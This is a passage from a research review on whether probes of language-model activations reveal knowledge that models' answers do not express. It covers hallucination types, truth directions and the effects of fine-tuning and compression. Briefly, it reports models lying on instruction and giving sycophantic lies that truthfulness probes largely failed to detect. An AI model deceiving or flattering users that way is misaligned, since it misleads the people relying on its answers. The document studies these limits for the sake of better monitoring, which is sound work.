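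Villuri and colleagues made no changes inside the model, but their margin is better evidence of use than a probe is, because it decides the answer whenever the model has to choose between YES and NO. Once the threshold is in the right place, the ranking in the margin produces correct answers. It is unknown whether that ranking comes from the signal the probe found in layer 18. The extra 0.076 that could be read only with the probe has no such connection to the output, and the model may never use it.

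### Claims that models know more than they say

Researchers noticed early that probes and answers can disagree. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on all three, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points. Cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common in only one set, which weakens the comparison to lying made in some earlier work. Often the probe was less confident when the answer was uncertain. In other cases, the probe and the model did well on different questions, and combining them gave better results than either alone.

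Liu and colleagues also pointed out that the comparison is uneven because a probe learns from many labelled examples and the model gets none. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on such examples, it answered more accurately than the probe on two of the three sets.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that the signal of whether a model's free-form answer is correct was strongest at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For one model's answers to trivia questions, a probe at those words separated right from wrong with an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best method based on output scores. They then had the probe choose among 30 answers to each question. It often found the correct one even when the model rarely gave it, and for some types of error this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points.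 But probes trained on one task rarely did better on another than the output scores did, so the signal was not a general detector of truth.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most careful case for hidden knowledge. The researchers define a model's knowledge of a fact as K, the share of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer in which the correct one gets the higher score. This is in effect an AUC for a single question. The score may come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its activations. If the probe gives a clearly higher K than every output-based score, they say the model has hidden knowledge. They tested three models on about 1,700 questions, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, with a difference of 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. The best output score was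 usually the probability of "True" when the model was shown an answer and asked whether it was correct.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma was far more likely to write "BMW" than "Volvo". The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones, which gave it a K of 1. Ranking the answers by the probability of "True" gave a K of 5/8. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

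A misplaced threshold cannot explain this gap, because K, like AUC, depends only on how the answers are ranked. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, which is true of their own task. But Gekhman and colleagues' result corresponds to the part that moving a threshold does not recover. That part may be larger in their result because recalling a rare fact is a different problem from checking an argument, or because the output-based scores were not the best possible.

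A probe's success may also have little to do with a particular model's private knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations on a question to predict whether a second model would answer it correctly. This usually worked about as well as using that second model's own activations, because models tend to find the same questions difficult. On questions where the two models differed, a model's own activations gave a modest advantage for facts and none for mathematics. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) similarly found that the average failure rate of five other models predicted a model's failures better than any probe did. Gekhman and colleagues' method is less open to this objection because it ranks several answers to the same question, which keeps difficulty constant.

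Two papers from October 2026 continue the argument. *Structured but Silent* tested whether four models could tell what a request requires, such as looking something up, doing a calculation or changing something in the outside world. Probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests, while the models' own written classifications were right for 54% to 69%. However, the probes had 1,600 labelled examples while the models had four, and the categories followed rules the researchers made up, such as judging a request strictly by its verbs. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how few examples the models had to learn the rules from. The paper also did not test whether the models use the information the probes read when they choose a tool.

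Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* that the wording of a question can disrupt a probe as well as an answer. Their probe detected whether a proposed answer was correct with an AUC of 0.815 when they asked "Is the proposed answer correct?", but only 0.650 when they replaced "correct" with "incorrect". They compared activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions and found a few directions that changed with the instructions. When they removed these directions from the probe, the AUC under the negated question rose to 0.802.

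Halfway through the network, the original probe worked about equally well under both questions. In the later layers it no longer did, which suggests that the models first assess the answer and then compute how to express that assessment. Pushing the activations along the original probe's direction also shifted the models' answers, so this signal has some effect on the output. But Jang and colleagues did not show that the assessment and its expression have separate causes, and leave that test to future work.

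### From checking an answer to writing one

Most concern about false statements is about text that models write themselves. When Villuri and colleagues asked their models to write the conclusions instead of judging them, the evidence for hidden knowledge largely disappeared. The researchers predicted whether a conclusion was correct from ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete. When correctness was judged by keywords, these features reached an AUC of 0.870 on new structures, and the probes reached 0.856. When two language models judged correctness more strictly, the visible features outperformed the probes for the 4-billion-parameter model, with an AUC of 0.947 compared with 0.818.

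These models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, so their errors were easy to see. The keyword labels added to the problem by marking 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, when the judges accepted only 5.5%. Because these labels depended partly on how the text looked, a probe could predict them by detecting that appearance. Its success would then look like evidence of an internal sign of truth, even when tested on new structures.

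This does not refute the earlier studies. Orgad and colleagues worked with larger models whose wrong answers were often complete and plausible, and Gekhman and colleagues compared short answers of the same kind. Length and completeness should predict correctness much less well in both studies. But to attribute a probe's success to hidden knowledge, a study needs to show that the visible text does not predict correctness just as well.

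The verification task avoids this problem by allowing only two answers, which also limits how far its findings generalise. A single threshold separates YES from NO, but no single number could correct errors in free writing, where the model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at every step and an early choice affects all the later ones. A model may also be able to recognise a correct answer that it would almost never produce, as with the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out*.

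It is also unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, since Villuri and colleagues tested none above 8 billion parameters and used only artificial problems in English. Some gaps shrink with model size. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), the gap between a probe and the model's own answers about the last letter of a word fell from 42 percentage points in the smallest models to about 1 in the largest. But the gap in *Causal Tongue-Tie* did not shrink in models of up to 72 billion parameters, so a larger model will not necessarily express what a probe can read.

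## False answers that look like correct recall inside the model

A probe that predicts whether a model's answers are true may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth, such as recall. When asked about a person, a model that has learned a lot about them retrieves stored information and is often right, while one that has learned nothing about them guesses and is usually wrong. A probe could therefore separate most true answers from most false ones just by detecting retrieval, but it would fail whenever the model retrieved the wrong information.

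Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that this is mainly what such probes detect.

### Errors with and without a link to the subject

The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to generate a true statement or the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago (he was born in Honolulu). The paper's example of a true statement, that Obama studied in Chicago, is wrong. He taught law there but studied elsewhere, so "taught" would make the same point. By contrast, a model with no information about Brenda Johnston may generate the claim that she was born in Portland, a plausible city with no particular link to her.

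Researchers call plausible but false output a hallucination. Cheang and colleagues call errors like "Chicago" associated hallucinations and errors like "Portland" unassociated hallucinations.

The researchers put 12,293 questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each asking for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of a person listed in Wikidata. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much the probabilities of the possible next tokens changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

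Mor Geva and colleagues had earlier described correct recall as a process with three steps. Early layers build up information about the person at the position of the name, attention in the middle layers carries it to the end of the prompt, and late layers extract the answer. Cheang and colleagues disrupted each step in turn. The disruptions that affected correct answers also affected associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated ones.

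This similarity is partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose the associated errors by their dependence on attention to the name. They acknowledge this and treat the results for the other two steps as independent support. But if an answer depends on information that travels from the name to the end of the prompt, corrupting that information in either place should also change the answer.

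The activations are better evidence, since the researchers did not use them to sort the errors. They measured how well two groups of activations separate with the silhouette coefficient, which is 1 for clearly separate groups and about 0 for overlapping ones. In Llama, it was 0.40 between correct answers and unassociated errors, but 0.002 between correct answers and associated errors. The low score still doesn't exclude a truth direction, because the coefficient uses distances across thousands of dimensions, and two groups could overlap in nearly all of them yet differ reliably along one.

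Detectors trained for the purpose give a more direct test. The table shows the AUC for telling correct answers from each kind of error.

| What the detector used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
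| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Page views alone detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Much of the probes' success with these errors may therefore come from detecting whether the model has learned much about the person.

The best probe still did better than chance on associated errors. Its AUC of 0.69 in Llama has a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.72, so the activations contain some information that separates false recall from correct recall. The probe may have missed some of this information, because it read only the last layer and other studies often find a stronger signal in the middle of the network. The way the researchers selected the errors may also have made the task harder, because when blocking the name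 shifts the probabilities a lot, the model was probably confident in its answer.

Cheang and colleagues also tried to train the models to decline questions they would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, Llama declined 82% of new questions of that kind. It declined 28% of questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so the training did not help it distinguish false recall from correct recall. Training on associated errors raised the refusal rate for questions of that kind to only 33%.

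### What a recall detector would score

Suppose that a feature detects recall perfectly but carries no information about truth, and that all correct answers come from recall. The feature ranks every correct answer above every unassociated error, and does no better than a coin toss between a correct answer and an associated error. Of Llama's wrong answers, 84% were unassociated and 16% were associated, so the feature would have

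AUC = 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.92

A researcher who saw only this figure might well call the feature a truthfulness signal. The AUC also depends on which people the questions are about. For the least-viewed people, 94% of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, which would give the feature an AUC above 0.99. For the most-viewed people, the shares were 34% and 14%, and the AUC would be 0.85.

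Whether a feature tracks truth or recall affects what its steadiness shows about a model's knowledge. Suppose a change to a model makes it name Chicago as Obama's birthplace instead of Honolulu, while the feature stays as high as before. If the feature tracks truth, the model may still hold the right answer but fail to output it. If it tracks recall, it would stay high even if retrieval had gone wrong, because the model is still retrieving something about Obama. In that case, its steadiness is no evidence that truthfulness is intact. A steady AUC isn't evidence either, since it would stay at 0.92 as long as recall remained distinguishable from guessing.

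Models sometimes answer wrongly even though they have the relevant knowledge, and behavioural tests can show this. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two candidates in questions about scientists, and separately asked them about the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. One version of Anthropic's Claude answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, yet chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those. These cases made up 61% of its errors. Both sides of this dissociation are tasks, as in Teuber's argument, so the model can clearly use the facts. But it is only a single dissociation, and combining two facts may simply be harder than recalling either one.

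### Signals from the question and from the answer

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, give a more favourable account of what probes detect. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was wrong, using 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "capital" and "South Carolina", in every layer up to the one the probe read. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's prediction and answer-anchored if it did not.

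Sorting cases by whether the verdict changes will always produce two groups that differ in that way, so Luo and colleagues tested the division with two other methods. They took correctly answered questions and replaced the subject with one from another question, which should make the answer wrong. This changed the probe's verdict much more often in question-anchored cases than in answer-anchored ones, and replacing random words had much less effect. They also removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. The probe's predictions shifted substantially in question-anchored cases but barely in answer-anchored ones.

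A second probe predicted each case's group from the ordinary activations, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.93 across three models and four question sets. Luo and colleagues used this probe to choose between two detectors, each trained on one group. For Llama-3-8B, this raised the AUC for detecting errors from 0.887 to 0.921 on one question set and from 0.702 to 0.746 on another. Two ordinary probes combined in the same way reached 0.891 and 0.712, so most of the gain came from training a separate detector for each group.

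The answer-anchored signal is hard to equate with truth. "Columbia" is the right answer for the capital of South Carolina and the wrong one for North Carolina, so a signal that stays the same when the question changes can't be tracking whether a bare "Columbia" is correct. It may instead reflect something about the answer that tends to accompany errors. The exception is an answer that repeats the question's content, such as "The capital of South Carolina is Columbia", which a model can judge without the question.

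The question-anchored signal is a better candidate because it depends on how the answer relates to the question. But an association also depends on that relationship, and "Chicago" is strongly associated with Obama. Luo and colleagues found question-anchored cases mostly among well-known subjects, which is also where Cheang and colleagues found most of the associated errors. Luo and colleagues did not test associated errors separately, so we don't know whether the question-anchored signal would detect them.

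A finding by Ashuach and colleagues also fits the recall account. A model's own activations had a modest advantage in predicting its factual errors. This advantage appeared in the early to middle layers and grew with depth, which they take as a sign of memory retrieval specific to the model.

### Text the models wrote themselves

Some of the early evidence for truthfulness signals came from ready-made statements, including absurd false ones such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell that used such statements, training probes on all topics but one and testing them on the topic left out. They reproduced the original result, with an average accuracy of 83% in the best layer of Llama 2-7b.

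They then replaced the false statements with new ones that the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones. Accuracy fell to 74% for probes trained on the original statements and to 77% for probes trained on the new ones. The probes were therefore detecting more than how improbable a statement was.

The probes were much less accurate on text that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues asked each model the same trivia questions ten times and kept the questions that it answered correctly about half the time. On these answers, the probes' average accuracy was between 56% and 59% for Llama, depending on the layer, and between 55% and 58% for a second model, OPT-6.7b. Moving the threshold made no significant difference. The probes had been trained on answers of the same kind, so the low accuracy was not due to a new type of material.

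In this test, the true and false answers come from the same questions, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting that a subject is famous or a question is easy. Accuracy dropped, as it should if earlier probes had relied on such differences. But the model gives conflicting answers to these questions, and it may have no settled representation of which answer is true. The dataset also contained the answers without their questions, which would remove any question-anchored signal. Gekhman and colleagues, who also compared answers to the same question, found that probes ranked them better than the output scores did. Servedio and colleagues' result is best read as a limit on one kind of probe in two older models.

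### Separating truth from what accompanies it

To find out which property a feature represents, researchers need cases where the candidates predict different values. For truth and recall, there are four combinations:

| Answer | True? | Recalled? | Feature tracks truth | Feature tracks recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama was born in Honolulu | Yes | Yes | High | High |
| Obama was born in Chicago | No | Yes | Low | High |
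| A lucky guess about Brenda Johnston | Yes | No | High | Low |
| A wrong guess about Brenda Johnston | No | No | Low | Low |

The two accounts differ only on false recall and lucky guesses, so a test set made up mostly of correct recall and wrong guesses cannot distinguish them, however large it is. Cheang and colleagues separated out false recall but treated all correct answers as one group, so their results do not show how the probes respond to lucky guesses.

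Negation also separates truth from association. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, although Paris and Australia have little to do with each other. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked nearly every false negated statement above nearly every true one. We would expect this if the probes were detecting whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same plain statements ranked both kinds correctly, which is good evidence that these layers represent something closer to truth than association.

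A direction can also be very consistent without representing what the researcher wants. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to compute two directions, the change in activations from no answer to a correct answer and the difference in activations between correct and wrong answers. The first was several times more consistent from question to question, but it mostly reflected the presence of any answer. In Gemma-2-2B, scoring the options along the first direction picked the right one for only 27.6% of multiple-choice science questions, compared with 66.5% for the second direction and 44.4% for the model's own probabilities.

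The wording of answers in a test set can also reveal which ones are false. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a common benchmark for detecting hallucinations, from a score that only measures how similar an answer's wording is to that of a reference answer. This shows that true and false answers in the benchmark differ in wording, so a high score there can't establish on its own that a probe detects truth. *PARALLAX* goes further and concludes that any probe with a comparable score is detecting phrasing. That doesn't follow, because the similarity score is computed from the reference answer, which a probe doesn't have.

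### Transfer to new material

A general truth signal should still work when the language or the topic changes. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained detectors on six models' answers to a set of questions in English or Arabic, and tested them in both languages. The AUCs for three of the models show how much the results varied:

| Model | English to English | English to Arabic | Arabic to Arabic | Arabic to English |
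|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Aya | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| SILMA | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.44 |

In Phi-4-mini, detectors trained in English or Arabic worked about as well in the other language as detectors trained in that language. In SILMA, detectors did worse than chance when tested in the other language. The detectors used the model's confidence in each token and measures of how its activations and attention changed between layers. Even in Phi-4-mini, they may have detected a sign of confidence or recall rather than truth, since such a sign could carry over from English to Arabic just as well.

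Transfer between very different topics is more informative. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on simple sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", could judge statements about cities, including negated ones, with an average AUC of 0.96. The AUC rose to 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. Knowing which cities are in which countries doesn't help with sums, so the two tasks probably share a more general signal. But transfer mostly failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, while a probe trained on those counting statements scored 0.82.

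Do such failures show that there is no general truth signal? Orgad and colleagues took the poor transfer of their probes between tasks as evidence against a universal one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, reply that a probe can miss a general direction that exists. Suppose that in one domain, true statements score 1 point higher than false ones on a general feature and 3 points higher on a local feature. In another domain, they score 1 point higher on the general feature but 1 point lower on the local one. A probe trained in the first domain might weight the features by 1 and 3. In the second domain, true statements would then score

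1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2

relative to false ones, and the probe would rank them the wrong way round. The general feature alone would have worked in both domains.

In their experiments with Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But the probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user (AUC about 0.55). A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. After removing the directions that worked across domains, Ying and colleagues still found others that worked in one domain and were nearly useless elsewhere.

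The success of joint training is weaker evidence for a single truth signal than it may seem, because a probe with thousands of dimensions available can add together several local features and look general in every domain it was trained on. Testing the probe on a domain left out of training is stricter. Probes trained on sums passed this kind of test on cities, but probes trained on other domains failed to detect sycophantic lies. The evidence therefore favours a signal that covers many plain statements, but not one that covers every kind of false answer.

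### Changing the feature

Interventions can help show what a feature represents and whether the model uses it. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of a smaller Llama model along different truth directions and tested it on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Pushing along domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The researchers suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, useful for monitoring a model but not part of how the model produces true answers.

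The domain-specific directions had the largest effect when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and almost none when it favoured the wrong one. This could mean that they strengthen whatever the model has recalled. Wrong answers associated with the subject would provide a sharper test. If a direction represents truth, pushing along it should make "Honolulu" more likely as Obama's birthplace and "Chicago" less likely. If it represents recall, pushing along it should make both more likely relative to cities with no connection to Obama.

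## The same model before and after compression or further training

Researchers need two versions of the same model to test directly whether a feature has changed. Developers routinely produce such pairs through post-training, in which they train a model that has learned to predict text to answer questions and follow instructions, and through compression, which makes models cheaper to run. Both steps can make some answers worse, and anyone with both versions' weights can compare the activations before and after.

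*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock divides this judgment into encoding, in which the model builds an internal representation of the text, and readout, in which it turns that representation into an answer. If post-training changes only the readout, the answers should change while probes find the same signal as before.

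### Telling human writing from AI writing

The texts were 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper passages and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock measured sensitivity, written d′, which is the AUC on a different scale:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0, an AUC of 0.76 gives a d′ of 1, and a negative d′ means the ranking is reversed.

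Probes had a median d′ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the newspaper passages and 3.70 on the summaries. The models' own answers were often near chance or below it. With the same prompt, the post-trained version did worse than the original in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change in d′ was −0.34 (95% confidence interval −0.56 to −0.11). For a model that started at chance, this would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. A misplaced threshold can't explain the drop in d′, just as it couldn't explain a drop in AUC.

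To check whether the signal also changed, the researcher can either train a probe on the original model and apply it unchanged to the new one (a frozen probe) or train a new probe on the new model (a retrained probe). A retrained probe alone can mislead, because it will find the signal even if further training has moved the signal to a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use.

| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely explanation |
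|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The signal is still there, in much the same direction |
| Fails | Works | The signal is still there but has moved |
| Fails | Fails | The signal is gone, or a simple probe can no longer read it |

Laubrock's frozen probes lost no more than 0.15 on average at any depth when reading from the text positions. At the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Retrained probes could still read the signal there, so it had moved. It had also weakened in some models, since in four of the six model families the retrained probes did worse on at least one set of texts after post-training, by up to 0.90.

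Laubrock also swapped activations between versions of two models, OLMo 2 and Apertus. In both models, the drop on the textbook summaries came from supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. The table shows the d′ of Apertus's answers after swaps at layer 16 of 32.

| Apertus | No swap | Text positions swapped | Later positions swapped |
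|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 |
| After fine-tuning | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 |

Swapping the later positions, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference between the versions and overshot it in one direction. Swapping the text positions did almost nothing, but in layers 2 to 12 they carried between 22% and 64% of the difference in Apertus and none in OLMo 2. Post-training had therefore also changed how Apertus encoded the text, even though the frozen probes at those positions lost little.

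Laubrock's training experiment supports the idea that readout can change on its own. OLMo 2 was fine-tuned on examples that included about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles. The model's d′ on the newspaper passages rose to 2.18, compared with −0.06 without the labelled articles, but its d′ on the chats fell to −0.58. Frozen probes at the text positions lost almost nothing. When the labels were random, frozen probes at the last position lost 0.86 on the newspaper passages while the answers stayed near chance, so a signal can also move without much effect on the answers.

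### Negated statements and stored facts

Laubrock repeated the comparison with true and false statements, including negated ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, retrained probes ranked every true negated statement above every false one, before and after post-training. The models' answers improved with fine-tuning, from a d′ of 0.80 to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and from −0.88 to 4.54, the highest possible value, in Apertus. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have improved only the readout, meaning how the models use the information they represent to answer.

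But before post-training, a probe trained on plain statements ranked the negated statements the wrong way round, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After post-training, new probes trained the same way scored 0.69 and 3.05 respectively. The models had come to represent the truth of plain and negated statements more similarly, which the perfect scores of the retrained probes could not show. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer 12 activations from the fine-tuned version into the original transferred 82% of the improvement. Much of the repair in this model was therefore in how it encoded the statement.

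For facts that a model has to recall, the answers and the signal mostly changed together. On a set of statements about diverse facts, post-training lowered the d′ of OLMo 3's answers from 1.61 to 1.34 and the probes' d′ from 1.89 to 1.64. In Qwen3, d′ fell by 0.17 for the answers and 0.13 for the probes. These drops are small, but they give no sign that the knowledge stayed the same while its expression got worse. Laubrock's main case is different because all the information needed to judge a text's authorship is in the prompt.

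### Truth signals in compressed models

There are two common ways to compress a model. Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, so that a 4-bit weight can take only 16 values and a 2-bit weight only four.

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, concluded that quantized models can "know" the truth internally and still give false answers. They asked models to judge statements as true or false, sometimes after telling them to lie, and some of these instructions produced many false answers. But in the upper layers of Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated true from false statements with nearly 100% accuracy under every instruction, in both the original and a 4-bit version.

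This doesn't show that quantization separates knowledge from answers, because the models were following an instruction to lie and the unquantized ones did so too. Without that instruction, 4-bit quantization left little failure to explain. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on plain statements fell from 97.2% to 95.1% with one method and 96.8% with another. A 2-bit version would be a better test, since its accuracy on negated statements fell from 93% to 49%. A second 2-bit version still scored 92%. (The paper's text says that the second version was the one that failed, but its results show the opposite.)

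Fu and colleagues also seem to have trained new probes for each version, so their probe results can't show whether the signal moved. Their other measure suggests that the signal weakened. For each layer, they divided the variance between true and false statements by the variance within each group, and found the clearest separation in the original models.

A probe can remain almost as accurate after such a loss. Suppose true and false statements are 10 standard deviations apart on some feature, and compression reduces this separation by 40%, to 6. With a threshold halfway between the groups, accuracy falls only from nearly 100% to 99.9%.

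Compression can also destroy knowledge. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) cites experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and 4-bit quantization reduced this to about 0.7. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The capital of [X] is" and applied the output weights to each layer's activations to see how strongly that layer favoured the right answer. Of 7,777 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B completed correctly, the 4-bit version got 2,116 wrong. In these cases the right answer still emerged in the middle and late layers, but more weakly, and it usually ended up among the top few candidates. In the 2-bit version it never emerged, and accuracy fell to zero.

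Damage early in the network can cause the right answer to narrowly miss first place, even if the readout is sound. In Llama, keeping only the first two layers at 8 bits corrected 68% of the 4-bit version's errors, and inserting the original model's activations at the subject's name in the early layers also helped considerably. Much of the damage in Llama therefore arose near the start of the network. In Qwen3 and Gemma 2, it built up more evenly across the layers. The 68% probably overstates the benefit, because the test included only prompts that the 4-bit version had got wrong, and almost any change to the weights would correct some of those by chance.

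Failures can also arise in the output layer. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studied models that had learned a preference for pandas through further training that left the output layer unchanged. Lowering that layer's numerical precision reduced the preference from 53–56% to 41–42%, while the base model stayed at about 17%. If only the output layer changes, the activations that reach it are identical for the same text, so no probe is needed to show that the signal is intact.

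### What a claim of no change needs

When compression affects earlier layers, it always changes the activations somewhat. In *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), a simple classifier could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of a model apart almost perfectly from the first quantized layer onwards. Anyone who claims no change therefore has to specify which feature stayed the same and how large a change would matter.

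A nonsignificant difference does not show that a probe performs as well after compression as before. Suppose a probe's AUC is 0.90 before compression and 0.88 after it, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.07 to +0.03. The change isn't significant, but the true loss could be as large as 0.07. If the researcher decided beforehand that a loss of 0.03 would matter, this result can't rule one out. A larger test with an interval from −0.02 to +0.01 would support the claim that compression caused no loss that large.

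Two sets of activations can be very similar overall and still produce different answers, so how much a change in activations matters depends on its effect on the answers. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) reports that pruning changes activations and logits only slightly, but that converting logits into probabilities amplifies the change. If the difference between two tokens' logits shifts by 1, the odds between them change by a factor of about 2.7.

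Results also depend on which property the researcher measures. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* found its preference direction almost intact at 8 bits. In a pilot study of two models, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) measured the distances between internal patterns for different emotions before and after 8-bit quantization. The two sets of distances correlated at only 0.22 in one model and 0.53 in the other.

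Overall accuracy can also hide changes in a model's behaviour. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) points out that a model can score 75% before and after quantisation without giving the same answers. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) quantised activations to 4 bits and found that each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers but gained 44 to 58 that it had previously got wrong, so the net loss understates how many answers changed.

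The probe must also have room to get better or worse. At the text positions, Laubrock's probes were already at their maximum in 89% of the measurements on the textbook summaries and 67% of those on the newspaper passages, so the chats are the main informative case. The probes' largest loss on the chats was 0.16. The models' answers got worse by 0.19 on average, but the confidence interval included zero. Overall, the chats are weak evidence that readout changed more than representation. The contrast is clearer in Gemma 3 4B and Apertus, where the d′ of the answers fell by about 0.5.

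The probe may also have been unable to detect damage. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs had a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, and a probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, scored 1.48. Both did better than the typical probe deeper in the network. Probes at the text positions might therefore stay steady because the model still carries the words forward, whatever else post-training has changed. Laubrock's swaps don't have this problem because they measure the effect on the answers.

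Zhou and colleagues provide a useful check for facts. Their measure hardly changed under 8-bit quantization, weakened at 4 bits and disappeared at 2, so it does respond to damage. But the test is crude, because 2-bit quantization destroyed almost everything. A better test would moderately impair a known set of facts and check whether a frozen probe detects the loss.

### When one ability fails first

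Compression can also produce dissociations between two tasks. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned four models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and recorded what share of the weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. The limit was 30–40% when the models had to recall the answer from training, and 50–60% when the prompt contained it. When the prompt gave the models a made-up answer to use instead of the real one, the limit was 70%.

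This order of failure may be a resource artefact, with recall needing more of whatever pruning removes. To check that the tasks using the prompt weren't just too easy, Jin and colleagues made one harder by lengthening the lists of numbers that models had to learn, from examples, to sort into two classes. When the lists went from four numbers to eight, the limit rose from 60% to 80%.

The higher limit may be due to the scoring. Guessing scores 50% on this task. If an unpruned model scored 52%, a pruned one that had lost the ability completely would drop by less than 4% of that score and would count as unharmed. In open-ended recall, guessing scores close to zero, so the same rule is much stricter.

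Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, compared writing an answer with choosing it from four options. They removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked questions in nine languages about passages in the prompt. Of the questions that the original model answered correctly in both formats, the pruned model could still choose the answer but no longer write it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. In these cases, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5. Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers the answer's rank without erasing the answer.

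They adjusted for the two formats' different starting points by dividing each drop in accuracy by the accuracy that the model could have lost. The drop was 21% of that amount for written answers and 5% for multiple choice. But this adjustment doesn't make the tasks equally difficult. Suppose the right answer scores 10, the best wrong answer in the whole vocabulary scores 9, and the best wrong option on the list scores 6. If pruning lowers the right answer's score to 8, the model will write the wrong answer but still choose the right one from the list. The same weakened signal produces both results, so the dissociation doesn't show that knowledge and expression are separate.

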